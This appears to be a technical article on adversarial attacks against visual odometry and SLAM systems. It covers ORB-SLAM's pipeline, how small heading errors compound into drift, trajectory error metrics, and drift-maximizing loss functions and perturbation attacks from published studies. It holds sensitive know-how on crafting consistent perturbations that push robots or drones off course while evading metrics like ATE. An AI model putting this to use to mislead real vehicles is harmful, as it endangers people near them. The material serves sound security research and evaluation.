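# Adversarial attacks on visual odometry and pose-estimation drift

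## How a camera-based system tracks its own motion, and what an attacker can change

Visual odometry (VO) estimates a camera's motion from the images it takes. Software compares each image with the one before, works out how the camera has turned and in which direction it has moved, and chains these small motions into a trajectory. The output at any moment is a pose, which is the camera's position and orientation. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) also builds a map of the surroundings as the camera moves and uses it to correct the trajectory. Both methods assume that most of the change between two images comes from the camera moving through a static scene. An attacker who alters what the camera sees can break that assumption and make the estimated pose diverge from the true one.

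Visual odometry (VO) is named after wheel odometry, which counts the turns of a vehicle's wheels. VO works better on loose ground, where wheels slip. *Visual Odometry Part II* (Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza, 2012) gives its relative position error as 0.1 to 2%, or roughly 1 to 20 metres over a kilometre. NASA has used VO on Mars since January 2004, starting with the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, whose 20-megahertz processors took up to three minutes to process one pair of views.

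Vehicles on Mars or underwater, and most indoor robots, have to work without satellite positioning. Xu, Deng and colleagues, in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, list robot vacuum cleaners, automatic guided vehicles and small drones among the machines that use SLAM. Outdoors, the camera usually supplements a satellite receiver, and the camera's estimate matters most when buildings block the satellite signal or someone jams it. Self-driving cars mostly locate themselves against detailed maps collected in advance, so visual odometry is one of several inputs.

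### From two images to one motion

A camera on a moving robot takes two images a fraction of a second apart. A feature-based system first reduces each image to a set of features, which are distinctive points, often corners, that it can find again in another image. Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza give 1,000 features as a rule of thumb for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The features should cover the image evenly because their distribution affects the result, so many systems divide the image into a grid and relax the detection threshold in any cell that yields too few.

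For each feature, the system computes a descriptor, a compact code for the pattern of brightness around the point. The ORB descriptor, which gives the ORB-SLAM programs their name, is a string of 256 bits. The system then matches each feature in the first image to the feature in the second whose descriptor differs in the fewest bits. In a row of identical windows, a feature has several candidates that are almost equally close. Some systems drop a match when the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best, and some keep only pairs in which each feature is the other's closest match.

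Some wrong matches still get through because of blur, occlusion or a change of light. Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza call removing them, or outlier rejection, the most delicate task in VO. The standard tool is RANSAC, which Fischler and Bolles introduced in *Random Sample Consensus* (1981) for data with a significant share of gross errors. The algorithm draws a handful of matches at random, computes the camera motion that would explain them, and counts how many of the remaining matches agree with it to within a set distance. It repeats this many times, keeps the motion with the largest count, and computes the final estimate from all the matches that agree.

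The number of draws $N$ follows from a short calculation. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the matches is wrong and each sample needs $s$ matches, a sample is clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^s$. To draw at least one clean sample with probability $p$, the algorithm needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^s\right)}.$$

With half the matches wrong and $p$ at 99%, RANSAC needs 145 draws for samples of five matches and 1,177 for samples of eight. Many implementations multiply the figure by ten for safety. This calculation accounts for stray errors, but RANSAC doesn't check whether the largest group of agreeing matches belongs to the fixed scene, and some attacks exploit this.

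The surviving matches determine a rotation $R$ and a translation $t$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the same scene point as seen in the two images, in coordinates corrected for the lens. Then

$$x_2^{\top}\,[t]_{\times} R\; x_1 = 0,$$

where $[t]_{\times}$ is the matrix that performs a cross product with $t$. In geometrical terms, the two lines of sight and the line joining the two camera positions lie in one plane. Five matches suffice to solve for the motion of a calibrated camera, up to a few alternatives. The matrix $[t]_{\times}R$ itself splits into four candidate motions, and Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós (2015), in *ORB-SLAM*, choose among them by computing the scene points under each candidate and looking for the one that puts most points in front of both cameras with a small error. The system then appends the motion to the trajectory, $C_k = C_{k-1}T_k$, where $C_k$ is the pose at frame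 $k$ and $T_k$ combines $R$ and $t$. Every pose therefore inherits the errors of all the motions before it, which is how drift arises.

The equation for $x_1$ and $x_2$ still holds if $t$ is doubled, so it does not determine the length of $t$. A camera that moves one metre past a wall ten metres away records the same images as a camera that moves ten centimetres past a perfect one-tenth-scale model of the wall one metre away. A single camera therefore gives the direction of travel but not the distance, and its arbitrary unit of length can change gradually over a long run, an error called scale drift. A second camera at a known separation removes the ambiguity. *ORB-SLAM2* (Mur-Artal and Tardós, 2016) treats the depth from such a pair as reliable out to 40 times the separation, or about 22 metres for the 54-centimetre rig behind KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. An inertial sensor,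 which measures acceleration and rotation, also supplies the missing unit. *ORB-SLAM3* (Campos, Elvira and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimates scale to within 5% after two seconds and to within 1% after fifteen.

### Networks that predict the motion directly

In learned odometry, a neural network does much of this work. It takes an image pair or a short sequence and outputs the relative motion, commonly as three numbers for rotation and three for translation. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit recorded trajectories. Some designs first estimate how far every pixel has shifted, called optical flow, and derive the motion from that, while others estimate pose directly from the images. A network trained on footage with known distances can estimate motion in metres from a single camera, because the usual size of cars or the usual height of a camera above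 the road suggests the scale. The geometric ambiguity remains, though, and the estimate can be badly wrong in surroundings unlike the training footage.

A neural network is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can compute how each pixel's brightness affects the output and which small changes raise the error fastest. This calculation doesn't work directly on the feature-based pipeline, because a corner either passes the detection threshold or fails it, a descriptor bit is either 0 or 1, and RANSAC samples at random. A network that goes straight from pixels to pose also lacks a separate step that discards inconsistent matches.

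### ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3

Much of the attack literature on feature-based systems targets two open-source programs, ORB-SLAM2 and its successor ORB-SLAM3. Both remain in wide use, and *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) counts ORB-SLAM3 among the most widely adopted SLAM algorithms. Each program runs three processes in parallel on an ordinary processor. The processes share a map of three-dimensional points and keyframes, which are the selected images whose poses the system keeps. The times in the table come from the original ORB-SLAM, which Mur-Artal and colleagues ran on a 2.2-kilometre robot recording.

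| Stage | When it runs | What it adjusts | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Every frame | The current pose only | About 31 ms (median) |
| Local mapping | Every new keyframe | Nearby keyframe poses and the map points they observe | About 384 ms (median) |
| Loop closing | Correction only on recognizing an earlier place | The trajectory and map as a whole | 0.5 to 4.7 s per correction |

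Tracking begins with a guess that the camera has kept its previous velocity. The system projects the known map points into the new image from the guessed pose, searches near each projection for a matching feature, and then shifts the pose until the projections fit. In Mur-Artal and Tardós's notation the pose is the solution of

$$\{R,t\} = \arg\min_{R,t} \sum_i \rho\left(\left\| x^i - \pi(RX^i + t)\right\|^2_{\Sigma}\right).$$

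Here $X^i$ is a map point, $x^i$ the feature matched to it, $\pi$ the projection into the image and $\Sigma$ the measurement uncertainty. The function $\rho$ reduces the weight of large errors, so that one bad match cannot dominate. This step is the smallest form of bundle adjustment, which optimizes poses and map points to minimize the error between the projected points and their matched features. The step corrects the initial guess for the current frame's pose but keeps the map fixed, so errors already in the map pass directly into the pose.

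When too few points match, the system loses tracking and has no pose for the frame, rather than a wrong one. ORB-SLAM2 then tries to recover by searching its stored keyframes for a similar view. ORB-SLAM3 searches several stored maps, starts a new one if the search fails, and merges the maps when the camera returns to a mapped area. With an inertial sensor, it treats visual tracking as lost below 15 tracked map points and estimates the pose from inertial data for up to five seconds before starting a new map.

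Local mapping corrects the small inconsistencies that tracking leaves. It computes new map points from features that several keyframes share, then adjusts neighbouring poses and points together. The original ORB-SLAM keeps a new point only if tracking finds it in more than a quarter of the frames where it should be visible and at least three keyframes observe it. Campos and colleagues attribute much of their system's accuracy to its continued use of older points. Most pure VO systems discard a point once it leaves the view, so they keep drifting even when the camera circles in one room.

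Loop closing corrects the drift that has built up over a long route. The system summarizes each keyframe as a "bag of visual words", a tally of the typical descriptors in it, and looks for old keyframes with a similar tally. After a geometric check, it aligns the two ends of the loop and spreads the correction along the trajectory. It can then run a full bundle adjustment. A false match would corrupt the map, so the designers were cautious about accepting matches. Campos and colleagues report that the recognition library behind earlier versions, with its checks in place, reached 100% precision at 30 to 40% recall, meaning it accepted no false places but missed most of the true ones. It was also slow to recognize places, partly because it waited for three consecutive keyframes to agree. ORB-SLAM3 checks the geometry first and then looks for confirmation in keyframes that are usually already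 in the map, so it finds more loops, and sooner.

As Xu and colleagues point out, a later stage of the pipeline may repair an error that an attack caused in a single frame, but each stage that can rewrite the trajectory also gives the attacker another target.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a system's input chosen to make its output wrong. The basic methods for finding one come from research on image classifiers. An odometry network $f$ estimates motion from input images $x$, and a loss $L(f(x),y)$ grows with the error between the predicted motion and the true motion $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to the images that makes the loss large while changing no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$.

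For small changes the loss is nearly linear, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L$. The largest increase available under the limit then comes from moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\right).$$

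One large step overshoots where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM but requires a gradient computation at every step. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. To steer the output towards a particular false motion, the attacker replaces $y$ with that motion and decreases the loss instead. The same procedure can optimize an adversarial patch, which is confined to one region of the scene, or a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on many inputs, including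 unseen ones.

Both formulas need the gradient, so they assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit images, observe the resulting poses, and adjust the perturbation by trial and error. A transfer attack does not require querying the target, because the attacker optimizes the perturbation against a substitute model and relies on the target making similar errors. These categories fit ORB-SLAM only loosely. Its source code is public, so an attacker can test attacks on an identical copy, but even complete knowledge of the program does not provide a usable gradient through its matching steps.

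### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who alters the digital image can change any pixel in any frame and coordinate the changes over time. In practice, this requires control of the camera's data link or the software behind it. Researchers often give themselves this access because it allows clean measurements. Their results show how sensitive the algorithm is, but are little help in judging how easily an outsider could exploit it. Xu and colleagues first edited extracted features directly, which threw off the estimate, but they judged the method impractical in the real world.

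An attacker can place an object in the scene without access to the machine, but gives up a great deal of control over the image. The object fills only part of the view, printing distorts its colours, and its appearance changes with distance, angle and weather. A poster on a wall also shifts in the image exactly as the wall does, so a correctly matched point on it is good evidence about the camera's motion. To do harm, the pattern must therefore cause wrong matches or a wrong response from a network. Feature-based systems also reduce the effect of concentrated patterns, because they spread their features over the whole image and filter outliers. Xu and colleagues observe that these systems often discard many of the points packed into a single patch.

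An attacker who uses light avoids some of these restrictions. Unlike a printed sheet, a projected pattern can move across a still surface, and it disappears when the projector is turned off. Light aimed at the lens can wash out part of the image and hide real features, or add bright spots that don't correspond to anything in the scene. Some cameras also register near-infrared light that people nearby cannot see. Distance and bright surroundings weaken all of these attacks, because the added light must be strong enough at the sensor to show up against sunlight or room lighting.

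## How small pose errors become drift, and how drift becomes an attack objective

A successful attack on one pair of images may change the estimated motion by only a fraction of a degree. The resulting error in position depends on where in the route it happens and on whether later errors point the same way. To trace this, take the starting pose as the origin and write the chain of estimated motions as a product of 4×4 matrices:

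$$C_n = T_1T_2\cdots T_n,\qquad T_k=\begin{pmatrix}R_k & t_k\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out the matrices gives the position after $n$ steps,

$$p_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_1R_2\cdots R_{k-1}\,t_k .$$

An error in one translation $t_k$ shifts the endpoint by the same amount. An error in one rotation does more harm because that rotation appears in every later term of the sum, so the error turns the rest of the route.

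Suppose the system estimates every step correctly, except that it adds a small rotation $E_i$, through an angle $\theta$, at the end of step $i$. The rest of the trajectory keeps its shape but swings about the point $p_i$, so the endpoint moves by

$$p_n'-p_n=(E_i-I)(p_n-p_i),\qquad \|p_n'-p_n\|\approx\theta\,\|p_n-p_i\|,$$

with $E_i$ expressed in the coordinates of the starting pose and $\theta$ in radians. The approximation holds for a heading error on flat ground. If the axis of rotation is not at right angles to the line from $p_i$ to $p_n$, the displacement is smaller. A heading error of 5° at the start of a straight one-kilometre run puts the endpoint 87 metres off, and the same error at the last step has no effect on it. The distance in the formula is the straight line between the two points, not the length of the route. If a robot drives a loop and returns to its starting point,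 an initial heading error displaces the far side of the loop but leaves the endpoint where it was.

Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019) derive the general version in *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM*. They combine the rotation and translation errors of each step into six numbers, carry these to the end of the chain with a 6×6 matrix, and add up the results. The sum is accurate as long as the errors are small enough to ignore their products.

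### A thousand steps of one metre

Take a robot that drives one kilometre in a straight line, in 1,000 steps of one metre, and misjudges its heading by 0.01° to the same side at every step. After $k$ steps its estimated heading is off by $0.01k$ degrees, and the sideways error at the end is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\sin(0.01^\circ\times k)\approx 87\ \text{m}.$$

Now let the heading errors be independent and average zero, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01°. Each one still swings the rest of the route, but left and right swings largely cancel. The variances add, so the typical sideways error is

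$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{1000}j^2}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1000^3}{3}}\approx 3.2\ \text{m}.$$

Errors in the length of each step grow more slowly. If every step is estimated as 1% too long, the estimated endpoint is 10 metres too far along. Independent length errors of 1% typically add up to about 0.3 metres.

| Error in each 1 m step | Growth with the number of steps $n$ | After 100 m | After 1,000 m |
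|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, constant 0.01° | $n^2$ | 0.9 m | 87 m |
| Heading, independent, 0.01° | $n^{3/2}$ | 0.1 m | 3.2 m |
| Length, constant 1% | $n$ | 1 m | 10 m |
| Length, independent, 1% | $\sqrt{n}$ | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |

Independent heading errors would have to be about 27 times larger, or 0.27° per step, to cause as much drift over the kilometre as the constant 0.01°. An attacker therefore gains more from making errors consistent than from making them large. Errors from added noise mostly cancel out, but a perturbation that turns every estimate slightly to the left can cause serious drift without producing any implausible motion.

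Scale drift is a similar consistent error. A single-camera system measures each new step against scene points whose distances it computed from earlier steps, so an error in its unit of length passes from one step to the next. If the unit grows by 0.01% per step, the last step of the kilometre comes out about 10% too long and the whole run about 52 metres too long. That is about five times the excess from a constant 1% length error, although the first step is wrong by only a hundredth as much.

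### Drift without an attacker

Metres of drift can also occur without an attacker. A corridor with blank walls gives the camera few features for estimating motion, so a system with an inertial sensor falls back on measured acceleration. The software integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant acceleration error produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An uncorrected error of 0.01 m/s² produces 18 metres of drift after one minute.

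In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift on a drone with two cameras and an inertial sensor, flying it through a corridor they had built and lined with white cloth on the walls and floor. Over five flights at 0.5 metres per second, the root mean square position error averaged 1.52 metres and the final error 2.5 metres. To reduce the drift, they let the drone create its own features. When the filter's information about position dropped, the drone released pebbles onto the floor or pressed a sponge against the wall to leave a mark. With both methods available, the average error fell to 0.99 metres and the final error to 1.24 metres.

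The team also flew 900 simulated missions through a corridor 33 metres long, at three speeds, with and without each kind of marking. They counted a run as divergent if its root mean square error exceeded 1.5 metres, a threshold they chose after seeing the results. Of the 900 runs, 305 (34%) diverged. The rate was 76% at 3 metres per second without markings and 4% at 0.5 metres per second with both kinds. Slowing from 3 to 1 metre per second did not significantly change the odds of divergence, but slowing to 0.5 did.

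An attack experiment needs more than one clean run along the same route for comparison. An error of two metres near a patterned wall is weak evidence of an attack if the system drifts nearly as far past a plain one. Scaramuzza and Zhang (2019), in *Benchmarking SLAM*, point out that most visual-inertial programs also give a different result each time they process the same recording, because of random sampling in RANSAC and the timing of parallel processes. An experimenter has to show that the attack's effect exceeds this variation.

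### Three measures of trajectory error

The usual definitions of absolute trajectory error (ATE) and relative pose error (RPE) come from Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues (2012), in *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems*. They recorded 39 sequences with a Microsoft Kinect, which supplies colour and depth images, while a motion capture system tracked the sensor's true pose. Let $Q_i$ be the true pose at frame $i$ and $P_i$ the estimated one. The two trajectories may start from different origins, so the evaluator first finds the rigid transformation $S$, a rotation plus a shift, that brings the estimated positions as close as possible to the true ones. The ATE is the root mean square distance that remains:

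$$\mathrm{ATE}=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\mathrm{trans}\left(Q_i^{-1}SP_i\right)\right\|^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\mathrm{trans}$ picks out the translation part of the matrix.

The RPE needs no alignment, because it compares motions rather than positions. Over an interval of $\Delta$ frames,

$$E_i=\left(Q_i^{-1}Q_{i+\Delta}\right)^{-1}\left(P_i^{-1}P_{i+\Delta}\right),\qquad \mathrm{RPE}(\Delta)=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\mathrm{trans}(E_i)\right\|^2\right)^{1/2},$$

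with $m=n-\Delta$. Setting $\Delta$ to 1 gives the drift per frame, and setting it to 30 gives the drift per second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. Sturm and colleagues advise against using the whole trajectory as a single interval, because that gives early rotation errors more weight than late ones, for the reason derived above. For SLAM systems they recommend averaging over all intervals.

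KITTI, the driving benchmark, measures drift over fixed distances instead of fixed times. For every stretch of the route from frame $i$ to frame $j$ with true length $\ell$, the evaluator computes the error $E_{ij}$ in the same way as $E_i$, and averages over all such stretches:

$$e_{\mathrm{trans}}(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}\frac{\|\mathrm{trans}(E_{ij})\|}{\ell},\qquad e_{\mathrm{rot}}(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}\frac{\angle(E_{ij})}{\ell}.$$

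Averaging again over several stretch lengths gives a translation error in percent and a rotation error in degrees per metre. Scaramuzza and Zhang report on a 2019 competition that used 40 to 120 metre stretches of drone-racing footage. The winner's errors were 7.0% and 0.26 degrees per metre, and the last of the five entries had a translation error of 36%. A translation error of about 1% was common on earlier, calmer recordings. Fast flying alone can multiply the error by seven, which is a useful comparison for any attack said to do the same.

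The segment error also depends on the segment lengths chosen. In the worked example, the constant heading error of 0.01° per metre gives a segment error of about 0.35% over 40 metres and about 1% over 120 metres. The constant length error of 1% gives 1% at both lengths.

The per-frame RPE doesn't reliably indicate how far an attack will push the robot off course. If the robot in the example turns before it moves, a heading error of 0.01° shifts its next position by 0.17 millimetres. The shift is this size for the constant errors and typically for the independent ones, so the per-frame RPE is about the same whether the robot ends up 87 metres off or 3. The error might also be too small to detect, because Sturm and colleagues put the frame-to-frame error of their reference poses at up to 1 millimetre and 0.5°. Measuring over longer intervals helps because the reference error doesn't build up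 in the same way, and it stayed below 10 millimetres across the whole capture area.

In ordinary benchmarks the choice of measure has mattered less. Sturm and colleagues found that ATE and RPE were strongly correlated and often ranked results in the same order. Zhang and Scaramuzza later gave a theoretical reason by treating the true trajectory as uncertain, rewriting both measures as probabilities, and proving that the two are equal to first order. Their relative measure accounts for the correlation between errors in neighbouring motions, which share a pose, whereas the usual RPE averages each interval's error separately. The proof therefore doesn't imply that a low per-frame RPE guarantees a low ATE, and an attacker can exploit this by producing small errors in one direction that accumulate over the trajectory.

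### What alignment removes

Alignment is necessary because visual odometry doesn't establish where the starting point lies in the ground-truth coordinates, but alignment also removes part of the error. In the example with a constant heading bias, the true route is a straight line and the estimated route is a gentle arc that ends 87 metres from the true final position. The root mean square distance between the routes is 39 metres when their starting poses are matched, and 6.5 metres after alignment, which lays the arc across the line.

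The endpoint error and the ATE also depend on where a rotation error occurs. If the robot makes a single heading error of 5° at its first step, the estimated route is a straight line in the wrong direction. Alignment rotates the route back, so the ATE is zero, although the endpoint was 87 metres off before alignment. If the robot makes the same error halfway, the endpoint is 44 metres off before alignment, but the route now has a bend that no rigid transformation can remove, and the ATE is 6.3 metres.

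In *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry* (2018), Zhang and Scaramuzza match the type of alignment to the sensor. They use a rigid transformation for a stereo pair and also adjust the estimate's scale for a single camera. With an inertial sensor, which measures the direction of gravity, only position and heading need to be aligned. For the robot whose steps are all 1% too long, rigid alignment leaves an ATE of 2.9 metres, and adjusting the scale as well reduces it to zero.

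Zhang and Scaramuzza call the procedure "inherently problematic" because the evaluator judges the estimate using an alignment computed from that same estimate. Their alternative averages over all possible alignments. *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry* (2016) describes a more practical method that needs true positions only at the start and end of a recording. The evaluator aligns the estimate separately to the starting and final segments, then takes the root mean square distance between the two aligned copies. This combines drift in scale, rotation and translation into one number that depends less on where the drift occurred.

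The objection is more serious for attacks than for benchmarks. A delivery robot plans its route in the coordinates of its starting pose, so an initial heading error that alignment removes from the ATE can still steer it into a wall. Aligning only the first few poses and measuring the error at the end would reveal the heading error, but Scaramuzza and Zhang consider that measure too sensitive to the shape of the route. An attack study should report both the ATE and the end error, and state how it aligned the trajectories.

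### How lost frames distort the error

The ATE squares every distance before averaging, so a few bad poses can dominate it. If 999 poses are perfect and one is 100 metres off, the ATE is about 3.2 metres. *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (2022) starts from this sensitivity to outliers and notes that earlier work on evaluation had not addressed it. ROS's documentation for the odometry program OpenVINS, *Filter Evaluation Metrics*, recommends the relative error because a sudden jump affects only the segments that contain it, so it has less influence on an average over many short segments.

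Missing poses cause the opposite problem. Most evaluations leave out frames without a pose, so an attack that disables the system can appear to improve its accuracy. If the robot with the constant heading bias permanently loses tracking after 200 metres, its ATE is 0.26 metres over the tracked part, compared with 6.5 metres for the complete run.

Each map that ORB-SLAM3 starts after losing tracking begins again at the origin. *VOCA* (2026), a paper on odometry for compressed video, scores ORB-SLAM3 only on the frames of its largest map. This avoids the huge errors, unrelated to drift, that would result from treating separate maps as one trajectory. The score still covers only part of the route, so it should be reported with the share of missing frames.

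The same selection effect appears between runs. D'Angelo and colleagues analysed accuracy separately for the 595 simulated flights that did not diverge. At 1 metre per second, the median error was 0.13 metres for flights with floor markers and 0.30 metres when the drone could mark the walls as well. But over the whole campaign, wall marking cut the odds of divergence by more than half. The two medians cover different sets of flights, and a setting that prevents difficult flights from diverging can look less accurate because those flights now count towards its median. The team concludes that the divergence rate should come first and accuracy second. In an attack experiment, that means reporting how often the system failed before reporting how far the remaining trajectories drifted.

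### Turning a measure into an objective

An attacker who can compute gradients needs a loss to increase. The simplest choice adds up the errors of the individual motions:

$$L_{\mathrm{frame}}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|\hat t_k-t_k\right\|^2+\lambda\,\angle\left(R_k^{\top}\hat R_k\right)^2,$$

where a hat marks the estimate under attack and $\lambda$ sets the weight of rotation against translation. Each term depends on only one image pair, so the loss is easy to compute, but it contains no information about direction. Suppose a perturbation turns the estimated heading 0.1° to the left at one step and 0.1° back to the right at the next, all the way along the kilometre. The endpoint moves sideways by less than a metre. A steady error of 0.01° moves it 87 metres, although its rotation term in $L_{\mathrm{frame}}$ is a hundred times smaller.

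The second choice is the distance between the estimated and the true endpoint,

$$L_{\mathrm{end}}(n)=\left\|\hat p_n-p_n\right\|.$$

*Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022) used drift as the target for attacks on a learned odometry network. Outside the network, the attacker multiplies the relative motions that the network estimates. Because matrix multiplication is differentiable, the gradient of the final position passes back through the product to every motion in the chain.

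Let $u$ be the unit vector from the true endpoint to the estimated one. If a small rotation $\phi_i$ turns the route after step $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{end}}}{\partial\phi_i}=(\hat p_n-\hat p_i)\times u .$$

The gradient for a rotation at step $i$ is proportional in size to the distance from that step to the endpoint, as long as the rotation pushes the endpoint in the direction of $u$. On the straight kilometre, a rotation that pushes the endpoint sideways has a lever arm of 999 metres at the first step and 100 metres at step 900. The gradient for a translation has length one at every step. An optimizer that follows these gradients therefore changes early rotations most, if the network responds similarly to the perturbation throughout the route.

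The gradient with respect to the perturbation $\delta$ combines all the steps:

$$\nabla_{\delta}L_{\mathrm{end}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ contains the rotation and translation gradients for step $i$, and $J_i$ describes how the estimated motion at that step responds to $\delta$. An attacker who can change each image separately can tailor each change to its step. A printed patch is the same in every frame, so a single pattern must be optimized for the whole sum. The optimization favours patterns that push the endpoint in a consistent direction, because opposing pushes from different frames cancel out. The vector $u$ initially points along the drift the system already has on the clean route, so the attack tends to begin by increasing that error.

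The endpoint loss has a weakness of its own. The estimate may wander far off the route and return near the end, or the route may close on itself so that early errors no longer show. A third option avoids this by adding up the endpoint error over partial trajectories:

$$L_{\mathrm{part}}=\sum_{l=1}^{n}L_{\mathrm{end}}(l).$$

A detour in the middle now counts, because some of the partial trajectories end there. Early rotations gain even more weight. On a straight route, a rotation at step $i$ contributes to every partial trajectory that ends later, and its effect grows with the distance travelled after that step, for a total of about $(n-i)^2/2$. A rotation error halfway along has half the weight of one at the start under $L_{\mathrm{end}}$, but only a quarter under $L_{\mathrm{part}}$. Nemcovsky and colleagues also use a version that includes partial trajectories from every starting frame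 and averages over those of equal length. They expected it to suit universal perturbations better, since it ties the pattern less closely to one route.

None of these losses is the ATE. An attacker who maximizes endpoint error has a strong incentive to turn the estimated trajectory early, but alignment removes early turns almost completely, so an evaluation that reports only the ATE may understate the attack. An attacker could instead maximize the ATE by recomputing the alignment at every optimization step, which would probably bend the trajectory somewhere along the route rather than turn it at the start.

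The same objectives apply to ORB-SLAM, but it has no usable gradients, so the attacker has to find an alteration by trial and error or design one from an understanding of how the matching fails. Random variation between runs makes trial and error harder, since a small improvement in the attack may be due to chance.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong path

All of these quantities describe error in the estimate. If someone carries the camera by hand, or a researcher replays recorded footage, the estimate can be 50 metres wrong without anything moving off course. A vehicle goes off course only if its controller uses the estimate.

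Suppose it does, and no other sensor corrects it. The controller steers so that the estimated position $\hat p$ stays on the planned path. If the estimate contains an error $e$, so that $\hat p=p+e$, then the true position settles near

$$p\approx p_{\mathrm{plan}}-e .$$

A vehicle that steers by a wrong position estimate moves off its path by about as much as the error, in the opposite direction. If the estimate wrongly places a robot two metres left of its planned path, the robot steers two metres to the right, and its own records show it on the path. This changes the camera's view, so a hostile pattern may look larger, smaller or more slanted, or be out of sight. The error may therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured on recorded footage, and only a closed-loop test can show which. Nemcovsky and colleagues ran such a test in simulation, with a simple path-following program that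 steered a drone by the estimated pose.

Most experiments with real vehicles do not go this far. In the cloth-covered corridor, D'Angelo and colleagues steered their drone with a motion capture system while the odometry ran alongside, a setup they describe as established practice for evaluating odometry. This protects the drone and keeps flights comparable, but researchers can then learn little from the drone's path about where its own estimate would have taken it.

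Scaramuzza and Zhang distinguish the pose that a visual SLAM system outputs immediately from the refined pose that it computes later, after bundle adjustment or loop closure. A controller can use only the immediate one. The final trajectory may therefore look accurate even if some poses were metres wrong when the vehicle steered by them, and a loop closure that corrects the map can't undo a collision. Tracking loss can also have physical consequences without any drift in the estimate. With no pose to follow, a ground robot may stop, while a drone has to hold its position or land using its remaining sensors.

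## Noise added to the camera frames

Two studies measured how much damage an attacker with full control of the video feed can do to systems that contain neural networks. In the 2022 study, researchers attacked a network that estimates motion directly and whose weights they had. In the 2025 study, researchers used noise computed on an unrelated image classifier to attack a SLAM system with a learned feature detector.

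### Gradient attacks on a pose network

*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation* (Chawla, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on SC-Depth, a pair of networks that learn from driving footage without recorded trajectories. The depth network estimates the distance of every pixel in a single image. The pose network estimates the motion between two consecutive images. During training, the software uses both outputs to redraw one image from the other's viewpoint, then adjusts the weights so that the redrawn image more closely matches the other image. The model had learned from KITTI sequences 00 to 08, and the attacks used sequences 09 and 10, which have 1,591 and 1,201 images.

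The attack computes perturbations with PGD in steps of one brightness level, on a scale of 0 to 255, and changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ levels. At $\epsilon=4$ it takes five steps, and the paper describes the changes as imperceptible. Each image pair gets its own perturbation, so the network sees two different versions of any frame in the middle of the drive, because that frame belongs to two pairs. A camera delivers each frame only once, so someone tampering with a live feed would have less freedom than this experiment allowed.

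The untargeted attack increases the same loss that training reduces, so it needs no ground truth. At $\epsilon=16$, the translation part of the RPE rose to 2.5 times its clean value on sequence 09 and 3.2 times on sequence 10, while the rotation part rose to 3.1 and 3.3 times its clean value. The attack affects the pose only indirectly, because the loss measures how badly the redrawn image fits, and a perturbation can worsen that fit by distorting the depth estimate while the pose estimate stays nearly right.

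The targeted attacks pull the pose estimate towards a chosen false motion. Chawla and colleagues tried three. One reverses the yaw, so that a left turn should look like a right turn. Another reverses the forward motion. The third inverts the whole motion, as if someone had swapped the two images. The table gives the RPE as a multiple of its clean value, first for sequence 09 and then for sequence 10.

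| False motion | Limit $\epsilon$ | Rotation error | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed yaw | 1 | 5.07 / 4.74 | 1.22 / 2.36 |
| Reversed yaw | 4 | 18.46 / 17.83 | 4.83 / 5.75 |
| Driving backwards | 1 | 1.36 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.23 |
| Driving backwards | 4 | 3.65 / 3.16 | 2.16 / 2.30 |
| Inverted motion | 1 | 2.56 / 2.29 | 1.24 / 1.44 |
| Inverted motion | 4 | 8.35 / 7.75 | 1.51 / 3.07 |

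The yaw attack raised the rotation error more than five times as much as the untargeted attack did, with a quarter of the pixel change. It also raised the translation error, although its loss contains only rotation. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network relies on features that link rotation and translation.

### What happens to the trajectory

A reversed yaw is an effective way to create drift. On a straight road the yaw is close to zero and reversing it changes little. In a bend, every frame contributes an error in the same direction. If the car turns through an angle $\psi$ and the estimate turns through $-\psi$, the heading is wrong by $2\psi$ when the bend ends, and after a further straight distance $D$ the position is wrong by

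$$2D\sin\psi .$$

A bend of only 5° followed by a straight kilometre would put the estimate 174 metres off.

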